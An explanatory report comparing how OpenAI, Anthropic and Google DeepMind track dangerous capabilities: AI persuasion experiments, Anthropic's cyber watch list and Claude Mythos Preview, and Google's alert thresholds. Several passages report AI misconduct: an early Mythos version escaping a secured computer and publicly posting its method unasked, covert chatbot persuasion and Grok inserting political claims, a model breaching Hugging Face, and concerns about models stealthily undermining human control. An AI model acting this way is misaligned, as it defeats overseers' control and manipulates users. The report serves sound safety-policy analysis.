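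The code may also have influenced Google, whose threshold appeared soon after the code's final text, but the only evidence for this is the timing. Flynn and colleagues credited the company's own research and its work with outside experts, and did not mention the code.

A legal list can keep attention on a risk after a company loses interest in it, but someone has to update the list. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter doubted that the EU's AI Office could do this. They warned that its staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that it was "nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". They recommended a dedicated foresight unit and regular reviews of the code, perhaps every two years. They also wanted a way to make emergency updates between reviews.

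### What the experiments found

When OpenAI removed persuasion, researchers had much less evidence about it than they do now. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the most demanding comparison with human skill. Its four experiments included 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI system that tried to persuade them, then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

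Ordinary online workers moved opinions by 4.7 points compared with the control group. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points. The debaters had picked their own topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points, 4.6 more than the elite debaters. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

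Hackenburg and colleagues then looked for the source of the advantage. In the first experiment, the AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The advantage seems to come mainly from supplying a lot of information quickly. That makes persuasion awkward to restrict, because people also want a model to do this when it answers ordinary questions.

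In these results, models outperform a typical person, the comparison that defined OpenAI's old Medium level. This gives some support to Bogen's worry about timing. The results don't establish that a model has reached High, because a short conversation about one policy can't show whether a model could influence a whole country.

The effects fade, but not completely. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that between 36% and 42% of the original shift remained a month after participants had talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o. AI systems can also affect what people do. In another experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found AI more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

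All these participants had agreed to a conversation in which someone tried to change their minds. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and file uploads, and 3,160 registered American voters spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version with secret instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The rest had an ordinary version, and some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

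The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit that compares a change with the normal spread of opinion. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also treated one question as a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500. The open conversation shifted this hypothetical vote by 21 percentage points, while the hidden campaign shifted it by about one point, too little to distinguish from no effect.

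One reason for the difference is that people had little exposure to the hidden campaign. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never saw a mention, even after the researchers added features to steer users towards economics. Adjusting for exposure only doubled the estimated effect, to 0.068, so low exposure doesn't explain the whole difference. A passing remark in a conversation about something else seems much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Participants also found the altered chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried this might lose customers.

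The researchers probably made persuasion easier by choosing a topic on which few Americans have firm views and by paying participants to have at least ten conversations a week. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, while a determined company could also train a model to be more persuasive or give it slanted sources.

### How far the results bear on severe harm

None of these experiments tests the harms that the frameworks describe. Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions on policy and gifts to charity. Nobody tried to convince people to act against their basic interests, which a Critical model could do under OpenAI's 2023 framework, and no ethics board would allow a realistic attempt. Akbulut and colleagues, working for Google DeepMind, studied 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India who discussed public policy, finance or health with the company's Gemini 3 Pro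 model. They say they measured low-level harm because deliberately causing serious harm to participants would be indefensible.

The experiments do help with parts of the causal chain. Hackenburg and colleagues show that a model can change minds once a persuasive conversation begins, and Velez and colleagues show that such conversations rarely happen unprompted. The rest of the chain depends on how many people the model reaches and what follows when they change their minds. If half of an electorate used the same chatbot and it won over one in every hundred of those users, the favoured side would gain half a percentage point, which could decide a close election. But OpenAI's framework measures harm in deaths, injuries and economic damage, so someone would have to estimate what the winner would do before a changed election result could count.

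The companies therefore disagree less about how persuasive models are than about how to count a slow harm spread over many people. Suppose a campaign during an epidemic convinces 1% of 20 million adults to refuse a vaccine, and one in a hundred of those 200,000 people dies as a result. The campaign would have caused 2,000 deaths, enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, despite having a very small average effect on people's decisions. If the disease were milder, the same campaign would kill hardly anyone, even though the model would be just as persuasive. This makes it difficult to choose a level of persuasive skill at which severe harm becomes likely.

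Speed matters as well, because OpenAI tracks only harms that are immediate or cannot be remedied. An influence campaign takes time, and officials, journalists and rival campaigns can respond to it. But a successful campaign also weakens the demand for a remedy, since it may have convinced the people who would have to ask for one. OpenAI has not published an argument that addresses this problem.

Difficulty of measurement is a weaker reason to leave persuasion out than it first appears, because researchers can test persuasion on thousands of volunteers with a control group, which nobody can do with biological weapons. Researchers in both fields have to use substitutes for the final harm, but biologists know many of the steps between a laboratory procedure and a weapon. Nobody has a comparable account of how a shift in opinion could lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic's statement that the capability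 was not well enough understood describes this gap better than a claim that nobody can measure persuasion would.

Good tests are also slow. Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it changed people's minds, so developers have to study people and can't rely on automated counts of those tactics. Velez and colleagues' study took about three months from the first enrolments to the final survey, far longer than most evaluators get with a model before release. A practical compromise would be to run short experiments on new models and study everyday use separately.

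The last part of the disagreement is about who should monitor persuasion, and the answer depends on who is doing the persuading. If a political group uses a chatbot to write propaganda, the developer can look for signs of it in account activity, so OpenAI's preference for monitoring after release makes sense. But the developer's monitoring doesn't protect users if the developer itself is steering them. Velez and colleagues describe how, in May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. They recommend independent audits, in which outsiders repeatedly send a chatbot the same questions and check whether its answers become more political.

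Outsiders can also measure how persuasive a model is. Five of the eight researchers behind the comparison with debaters work at the UK's AI Security Institute. But outsiders usually cannot see how often persuasion reaches the public, because developers hold the conversation records. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis that found elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with its Claude models in one week of September 2026. If every large developer regularly published such figures, they would show whether the opportunities for persuasion were growing, and would cost far less than a full set of experiments for each new model.

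## Cyber operations at Anthropic: from watch list to Mythos Preview

When Anthropic left persuasion out of its commitments in May 2025, cyber operations was the only entry on its watch list. Eleven months later, the company withheld a model from general release, largely because the model was good at hacking. By then Anthropic had deleted the watch list, and its safety policy did not require it to withhold the model.

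### Why cyber had no threshold

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has revised it repeatedly. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, had two capability thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and two for automated AI research.

Anthropic put cyber operations on a separate list of capabilities that "require significant investigation". The entry covered the ability to greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, such as large network intrusions that are hard to detect. Anthropic did not set a threshold because it did not yet know what level of ability would be dangerous or which safeguards would be appropriate. It also thought stronger safeguards might be unnecessary, since defenders could use the same skills.

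The possibility of defence explains much of the difference between cyber and biology. Anthropic set a threshold for helping novices obtain weapons because such help could greatly increase the number of people able to cause mass harm, with "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities". In computer security, a defender who finds a flaw before an attacker does can repair it, though everyone who uses the software then has to install the repair.

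Anthropic promised to consult cyber experts, test models before or after release, and publish notable results. It would also consider phased releases and different levels of access for different users. It aimed to set thresholds and safeguards in a future version of the policy.

The two lists also differed in what Anthropic would do when it was unsure. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a weapons threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed that threshold. It made no such promise for cyber, so an unclear result would lead only to further study.

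Anthropic used commissioned reports, experts, forecasters and industry contacts to set these priorities, but outsiders cannot tell how it weighed them. For example, the forecasters may have expected dangerous hacking capabilities to arrive later than dangerous biological capabilities, or the experts may have considered them less harmful.

Cyber operations had been on Anthropic's watch list since at least October 2024, according to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an analysis of that month's revision of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic also added a threshold for AI research in that revision and downgraded autonomous replication from a threshold to a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing. It had decided that replication, at the level it first had in mind, did not need the stronger safeguards. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records two more revisions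 in 2025, and neither entry mentions cyber. Cyber therefore spent at least 16 months on the watch list without getting a threshold.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the measures Anthropic would take whatever its rivals did from those it thought the whole industry should adopt. Anthropic also promised a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the overall danger from its models. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that the company dropped its earlier commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place.

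Anthropic mainly argued that a company that pauses alone may let less careful rivals take the lead. Williams and Freund add that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. They were unhappy about the lost commitment but ended up more positive about the rewrite, partly because they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

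The rewrite also changed which capabilities Anthropic formally tracks:

| Danger | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Threshold, for help to state programmes | Threshold, for help to expert-backed teams | Threshold, reworded |
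| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Included in the weapons thresholds | None | None |
| Automated research | Two thresholds, for AI research | One threshold | One threshold, reworded |
| Sabotage by AI systems | No separate threshold | Threshold | Threshold, renamed |
| Cyber operations | Watch list | None | None |

Anthropic removed both the watch list and its only entry, cyber operations. Williams and Freund note that the policy gives no reason for dropping cyber, and suggest that Anthropic may have come to think it unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The policy's definition of catastrophic risk supports that reading. It covers the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and a cyberattack could cost billions of dollars without coming close to that scale.

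Anthropic's risk analysis still included cyber operations. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February under the new policy, the company considered how a model with access to an important organisation might sabotage it, and listed exploiting security flaws as one possible method. Anthropic also handles legal requirements in a separate compliance framework, and the EU's code of practice names offensive cyber capabilities as a risk that developers must assess.

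The August edition still left cyber out of the core threat models, which thezvi, in his review *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds "odd, even now". He understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough, but thinks Anthropic has to deal with them in practice. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the edition's cyber content, Anthropic does consider cyber ability when assessing another danger, that rivals will train their own models on large numbers of Claude's answers. It counts such an attempt as successful if the resulting model improves at high-risk tasks, including cyber offence.

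### Why the biology threshold was hard to apply

Experience with biology had made Anthropic less confident in thresholds. In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high, because answering questions about biology is much easier than making a weapon.

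Anthropic looked for better evidence, including by supporting an extensive laboratory trial. The results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. If a trial takes nine months and a developer produces a better model every three, the results describe a model three generations old. They can still justify concern, since a newer model will probably be at least as helpful as the old one. But a reassuring result reveals little about the newer model, so it gives a developer little reason to forgo additional safeguards.

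Anthropic dealt with the uncertainty by adding the safeguards anyway. That protected against a missed danger, but the company found that its case for asking rivals and governments to act was weak because it was unsure itself. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade the whole industry that a danger now existed.

Anthropic also found it hard to say with confidence whether Mythos Preview had crossed the threshold for known weapons. It added that it may put less effort into settling that question when the necessary safeguards are already in place. This makes sense for managing one model's risk, but it leaves outsiders with a less precise record of what models can do.

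In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new weapons. The old wording, "significantly help", could describe almost any useful research tool. The threshold now depends on whether a team with millions of dollars and recently trained PhDs could use the model in place of one of the few hundred people in the world with the necessary expertise. It also now covers weapons comparable to COVID-19 or worse, rather than only those far worse. The new wording makes the required ability clearer, but specialists are still needed to judge whether a model can replace a world-class specialist.

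Automated research was no easier to define. Under version 3.0, a model would cross the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic combined many benchmarks into a single score and compared its models' recent rate of improvement with their earlier rate. The recent rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast, depending on where the company divided the two periods. Anthropic still judged the model to be below the threshold, mainly because staff who used it every day found that it was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers. The company had also interviewed its researchers and traced the faster progress to human work. It reworded the threshold in April and again in July, when it acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

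Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic assessed an unreleased model, Model 2, in August and was less confident than in earlier reports because Anthropic's most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

### What the tests of Mythos Preview found

Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available to its staff on 24 February 2026, the day its revised policy, which left out cyber operations, took effect. The company had seen signs during training that the model would have very strong general abilities, but when it revised the policy, it may not have known how well the model could hack.

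Anthropic had mostly measured cyber ability with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 challenges in Cybench, a public set, and Mythos Preview solved each one in all ten attempts. The company concluded that Cybench was no longer very informative about leading models, since a perfect score does not show how much more a model can do.

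CyberGym left more room for improvement. In each of its 1,507 tasks, a model gets a general description of a known flaw in real software and has to reproduce the flaw. Mythos Preview scored 0.83 on its first attempts, compared with 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6, the previous best model, and 0.65 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview solved about 240 more tasks than Opus 4.6 and failed roughly half as many.

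The largest jump was in turning flaws into exploits, which are working attacks. In earlier work on the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic turned this work into a test that gave each model 250 attempts, starting from crashes Opus 4.6 had found. Mythos Preview did far better than both older models. It could use four flaws to take control of the test program, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably. The test left out some of the browser's normal protections, so these results do not mean the model could break into a fully protected copy of Firefox.

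These results suggest that whether the model crossed a cyber threshold would have depended heavily on which skill the threshold measured. A developer looking only at CyberGym would have seen a large but fairly ordinary improvement. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, a paper by Anthropic researchers (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), describes the model's skill with exploits as one of the main reasons for its restricted release. The researchers were most concerned that it could carry an attack from a flaw through to a complete chain of exploits.

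Anthropic also tried the model on software in everyday use. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting it. The model found nearly all the flaws without human guidance.

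Outside testers found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. In their tests, it did not complete a simulation of an industrial control system or find a new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date test environment. The simulated networks also lacked active defenders. The AI Security Institute also found that the model improved on earlier ones.

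Anthropic attributes the model's cyber skills to its strength in coding and reasoning. Under version 2.2, Anthropic was already testing whether models could do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. It used those tests as an early checkpoint for automated AI research and thought they might also give warning of other dangers, such as autonomous replication. If models that get better at programming also get better at hacking, the company could have used the same tests as an indicator of cyber skills.

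### The decision to restrict access

Anthropic held a 24-hour review before giving staff wide access to Mythos Preview, the first time it had done so for a model. Reviewers looked for signs that the model might act against Anthropic's interests on the company's systems. The review did not determine what outsiders might do with the model, and it missed some problems inside the company too. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to escape from a secured computer and send a message to a researcher. The model did so, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had not known how risky these early versions were when it first used them.

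On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. The company gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It monitored the partners for misuse but did not block suspicious requests automatically, because legitimate security work often resembles an attack.

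Anthropic wrote in the system card that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The company had concluded that wide access could help attackers before defenders had time to repair the flaws. In Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests Anthropic's models for such dangers, called the model "extremely autonomous".

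Anthropic later loosened its restrictions on this class of model. It released Claude Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but has filters that block more requests. Mythos 5 remained available by invitation. In October 2026, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals. The watch list had proposed considering a similar system in May 2025.

### Whether the watch list worked

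There is a good case that testing without a threshold was enough. Anthropic found the dangerous ability before it released the model, and it acted even though no rule required it to. It had people who knew how to test for hacking and who kept testing after the watch list disappeared. They could also change their tests when the old ones became too easy, whereas a threshold written in 2024 might have depended on capture-the-flag scores, which could no longer distinguish among the strongest models by 2026.

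Because Anthropic had not fixed its response in advance, it could also consider how the model might help defenders. Keeping the model to itself would have left thousands of flaws unrepaired until someone else found them. But Anthropic could also have written a cyber threshold that called for restricted access first and a wider release later. Its rules for stronger safeguards had allowed different protections for trusted users since October 2024.

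The first argument against the watch list is that a cyber threshold might have pushed Anthropic to start developing safeguards earlier. Anthropic says its biology threshold pushed it to develop better filters for dangerous content, which it began using in May 2025. When Mythos Preview arrived, the company still needed to develop cyber safeguards that would make a general release safe, and it planned to try new ones on a less capable model first. If it had started earlier, it might have had more options in April than a very limited release.

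Anthropic also had to set its standard for a wider release when it already had a powerful model. That is an awkward time to set one, since every month of delay costs revenue and gives rivals a chance to catch up. Outsiders could approve of what Anthropic did in April, but with no earlier commitment to judge it against, they could not have predicted it from the policy or held the company to it.

A threshold would not have guaranteed good protection. In biology, Anthropic had a threshold, suitable safeguards and a stated policy, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's biology filters did not cover those 133 million conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. In cyber, restricting the strongest model did nothing about misuse of the others. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes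 suspected state-sponsored groups and criminals who used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models in cyber operations.

The watch list seems to have given Anthropic a reason to keep testing but not to have led to a threshold, which was its stated purpose. Anthropic's good decision in April is weaker evidence for the approach than it looks, because the change was so obvious. If the CyberGym score had instead risen from 0.67 to 0.83 in equal steps over four models, each would have improved by only 0.04. No single model would have stood out as the one to hold back, and a company without a threshold could have released all four.

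### What OpenAI's threshold added

OpenAI had tracked cybersecurity since its first framework in 2023, so it had already written down what should happen when a model became dangerous. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic planned similar releases in spring 2026. Axios reported in April, citing a person familiar with the plans, that OpenAI was finalising a model similar to Mythos Preview and would offer it to a small set of companies through an existing programme for trusted security users. Anthropic announced a new programme along with its model. Formal tracking may have helped OpenAI prepare, but a company can set up such a programme without a threshold.

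The companies differed more clearly in what they had promised to do before release. OpenAI's rules for the Critical level also apply during development, so its doubts about Astra led it to restrict internal work in August. Anthropic had no comparable cyber rule for Mythos Preview, and its staff used the model for six weeks before the company announced its decision. OpenAI's threshold did not guarantee safety, since one of its unreleased models breached Hugging Face that summer. But OpenAI had committed in advance to act if it had doubts about a model's hacking ability, while Anthropic had made that promise for biology and AI research but not for cyber.

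## How often to look again: Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

A promise to restrict a dangerous model is useful only if somebody tests the model in time. Developers update their models too often to assess every version fully, so safety teams have to decide when a model has changed enough to need a full assessment.

Google DeepMind has planned for this problem since it introduced its Frontier Safety Framework, when it promised to test models "frequently enough that we have notice" before they reached a dangerous level (Google DeepMind, 2024). The fourth edition, version 3.1, came out on 17 April 2026. It was still the newest in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

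### Critical and tracked levels

The framework's main thresholds are its Critical Capability Levels. To set one, Google works out the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then identifies the minimum abilities the model would need. Version 3.1 added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe. OpenAI, by contrast, uses "tracked" for the capabilities it takes most seriously.

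| Domain | Critical level | Tracked level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources cause severe harm | Helps the same people carry out attacks that could cause significant harm |
| Cyberattacks | Helps with high-impact attacks that cause severe harm | None |
| Harmful manipulation | Changes beliefs and behaviour enough to cause severe harm (exploratory) | None |
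| AI research and misalignment | Acceleration level 1: people have used it to speed up AI progress substantially. Automation level 1: can fully automate any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that Google can't rule out its significantly undermining human control |

Flynn and colleagues wrote in an April update that the lower tier should help the company notice less extreme risks sooner. If a model reaches either weapons level, Google has to develop safeguards, test them and approve the remaining risk internally before releasing it. At the critical level, Google must also write a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, which outsiders or colleagues can assess.

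The tracked level for stealth also applies to models that only Google's staff use. Once a model reaches it, Google periodically assesses the risk that the model will act against its operators. If the risk from internal use is too high, Google adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. This is a firmer arrangement than in Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which still called the company's approach to misalignment exploratory.

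In the review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI researcher welcomes the lower tier but finds its definitions vague. The two weapons levels differ only in whether the harm is "significant" or "severe", and Google does not explain the difference. OpenAI at least gives a figure of thousands of deaths or grave injuries. The researcher also couldn't tell which tests would show that a model had reached the tracked level for stealth, which is arguably the most important one to get right.

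By October 2026, Google was assessing models against both tiers. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about five pages on the critical weapons level and about one on the tracked level. For loss of control, it has about four pages on the tracked level and two on the critical levels.

### From a new version to a full assessment

Google starts by identifying risks. It considers a wide range of possible harms, using its own experts, internal risk lists and outside research. It has settled on the four domains in the table, and for each one it writes scenarios of how harm could occur.

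Google fully assesses every new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. It can make an exception for a small release, for example to a few trusted testers, if it judges the risk acceptable. It sets no similar deadline for a model that only its own staff use.

Google does not automatically repeat the full assessment for later versions of the same model. After a round of post-training (the further training that shapes a model's behaviour and skills), it checks for a material change in capability. It considers the version's origin, size, scores on general tests and the kinds of data it handles. Google requires another full assessment if the version has meaningful new or improved abilities that the company believes could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. To help decide, it may run lighter versions of its danger tests, including automated ones.

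Google compares each version with the last one that had a full assessment, rather than with the version immediately before it, so a series of small improvements can still add up to a material change.

The check is weaker when a dangerous skill improves but general test scores barely change, as could happen after a round of training in computer security. The light danger tests might detect the improvement, but Google only says that it "may" run them. Running the automated ones on every version would fix much of this weakness and take little expert time.

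In a full assessment, Google runs "early warning evaluations" based on its harm scenarios. It gives the model tools and extra computing time to estimate what people could build with it. For AI research, Google can also use evidence from its own laboratories, because it doesn't expect outsiders to put significantly more effort into speeding up that work. In the Gemini 4 Argon report, Google found no significant overall acceleration of AI research, though models were automating parts of it.

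The acceleration level for AI research is a lagging indicator because Google can confirm that a model has reached it only after the acceleration has begun. Any advance notice has to come from an earlier warning. One of OpenAI's definitions of the Critical level for self-improvement is also a lagging indicator.

### How large a safety buffer has to be

That earlier warning is the alert threshold, which Google sets slightly below each critical level. The gap between the two is the safety buffer. When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google examines how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response plan, which usually involves adding safeguards. If progress is too fast for the buffer, the company may test more often or move the alert threshold.

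The framework gives neither a fixed interval between full assessments nor a size for the buffer, but we can estimate the buffer needed under simple assumptions. If a measured ability doubles every four months and full tests are six months apart, the ability grows by a factor of 2 to the power of 6/4, or about 2.8, between tests. A model just short of the alert threshold at one test could be about 2.8 times as capable at the next. To keep that model from passing the critical level unnoticed, Google would have to set the alert threshold at or below 1/2.8, or about 35%, of the critical level.

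If the ability doubles every seven months, it grows only 1.8 times between tests, so the alert threshold can be 55%. Outside evaluators estimate such doubling times from the length of the tasks that models can complete.

These figures leave no time to respond. A model just below the 35% line at one test could reach the critical level on the day of the next, so the alert and the danger would arrive together. If a team needs two months to prepare safeguards, the buffer has to cover eight months of growth instead of six:

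| Doubling time | Highest alert threshold, tests every six months | With two months to prepare safeguards | Highest alert threshold, tests every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | 35% | 25% | 59% |
| Seven months | 55% | 45% | 74% |

Testing twice as often allows a much higher alert threshold but doubles the work. Poor elicitation requires a lower threshold. If testers bring out only 80% of what a model can do, a true ability of 35% appears as 28%.

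The calculation only works on a scale where doubling is meaningful, such as task length. A model that answers 60% of a test's questions correctly can't double its score. For tests like that, a team needs harder questions or an expert's judgement of how much ability the remaining questions require.

The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that one Google model crossed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks without reaching the critical level. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports the same result for a later model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. We would expect this if the buffer works, since an alert should come before the danger. But once models routinely cross the alert threshold, we learn little from another crossing, and it is more useful to ask how far each model is from the critical level. A tracked level for cyberattacks would give Google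 an intermediate point at which to act.

Google can also respond to an alert by moving the alert threshold, if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is sensible when a test exaggerated the danger, but it would be a mistake if the ability were still growing quickly. With a doubling time of four months, a model at 60% of the critical level would reach it in about three months, halfway to the next test in our example.

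### Anthropic's trigger and its replacement

Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests every three months and a sixfold buffer, measured in effective compute. This measure combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. A model has four times the effective compute of an older one if it performs as well as the older one would have with four times the training compute.

In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished its latest tests three days late, and said that the delay had improved them. Some tests had omitted basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and using the best. In one area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because it couldn't predict a buffer with confidence using its methods. The company concluded that the three-month schedule had led teams to prioritize frequent testing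 over good testing.

It therefore moved to a slower schedule, which was still in force in May 2025. Under that version, Anthropic first ran a preliminary check to see whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. Either of two changes was enough to require a comprehensive assessment:

- a fourfold rise in effective compute, as measured by automated tests in areas relevant to the risks
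- six months' worth of further training and other improvements, such as better prompts and tools

Anthropic measured the second change by elapsed time because it had no good way to measure how much the improvements helped. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order an assessment at any time. Otherwise, the model needed no further testing.

Anthropic aimed to finish a comprehensive assessment within about a month. Staff had to forecast informally how the results might change before the next assessment. If a model fell just short of a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready. This limit could protect the buffer by slowing the growth of the model's capabilities, whereas Google's alert threshold only detects growth that has already happened.

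Anthropic's published numbers gave it less room to postpone a test than Google has under its more general wording. But effective compute is a poor measure of any particular danger. A fourfold increase might make a model slightly better at chemistry and much better at hacking, and nobody could infer either change from the increase in compute alone.

Anthropic dropped this trigger when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and its regular Risk Reports now set the schedule. Under the July version, Anthropic must also publish an extra analysis between reports when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. It must do the same within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

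Anthropic gives no number for "significantly", and the 30 days begin with its own decision rather than with the first use of the model. A sharp rise in hacking ability would not start the 30 days unless the company connected it to one of those two risks. Williams and Freund consider the Risk Reports valuable for transparency but point out that they still depend largely on what the company reports about itself.

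OpenAI runs the tests when it releases a new frontier model. Its Safety Advisory Group decided that o3 and o4-mini, the first models released under the 2025 framework, had not reached the High threshold in any tracked category. Testing at launch keeps untested models from reaching the public, but staff may have been using the model for weeks by then.

### When progress comes in jumps

The buffer calculation assumes that abilities improve steadily. Anthropic made much the same assumption in 2024, when it said that its lack of a buffer posed minimal risk because abilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew. It warned that it might need numerical predictions in the future.

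In the earlier example of an ability that doubles every four months, let the critical level be 100 and the alert threshold 35. A model that scores 30 doesn't trigger an alert. Steady growth would take it to about 85 by the next test. But if a new training method quadruples the ability instead, the model reaches 120, passing both the alert threshold and the critical level between two tests.

Google could prepare for larger jumps by lowering the alert threshold, but it would get many more early alarms. Guarding against a tenfold jump would require a threshold of 10, which a steadily improving model line would cross more than 13 months before reaching the critical level. Staff might stop taking the alerts seriously after a year of them without danger.

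If the whole jump happened in one training run, it would help to test snapshots during training and to test the new model before anyone relies on it, but testing every three months instead of six would not help. Google's process allows tests on snapshots, but the only deadline it sets for a full assessment is before release.

Some jumps come from the choice of test. Suppose a model has to get all ten steps of an attack right. If it succeeds at each step 70% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes the attack in about 3% of attempts. If it improves to 90% per step, it succeeds in about 35%. A team that measured only complete attacks would see a twelvefold jump, while a team that measured each step would see a gradual improvement. This may partly explain why Claude Mythos Preview improved so much more at building working exploits than at reproducing known flaws.

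Developers can therefore get earlier warnings by testing the parts of a dangerous task as well as the whole. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google's cyber tests included eight challenges covering four component skills: reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and avoiding detection. These tests could miss a model that suddenly became better at combining the skills, so a team would still need some tests of complete attacks.

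### How Google justified its priorities

Google's tests cover only the domains it has chosen, however well it times them. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates developers' risk management, published scores for twelve companies' frameworks. Their paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), uses 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives Google DeepMind 20% overall, slightly above the median of 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%.

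Google DeepMind had the second-highest score, 43%, for the range of risks it covered, and it was the only company to cover all four domains that the researchers suggested. But it scored 10% or less for explaining why it had left other risks out, as did every other company except Anthropic, OpenAI and G42.

The low mark seems fair. Google says early research pointed to its four domains as the most likely sources of serious harm, but it doesn't list the candidates it rejected or give its reasons. An outsider can't tell whether the company studied and dismissed a danger missing from the list, or never considered it. The GovAI reviewer, writing about the later version 3.1, also thought Google could better justify the levels it had chosen.

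The overall score is less informative. Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies promised in their frameworks, not their system cards or research papers, so Google got no credit for its long reports on individual models. They also checked whether a framework described a process, not whether the process was good. Meta finished one point ahead of Google DeepMind in their ranking, while AI Lab Watch's assessment gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. SaferAI had also helped G42, which came third, to write its framework.

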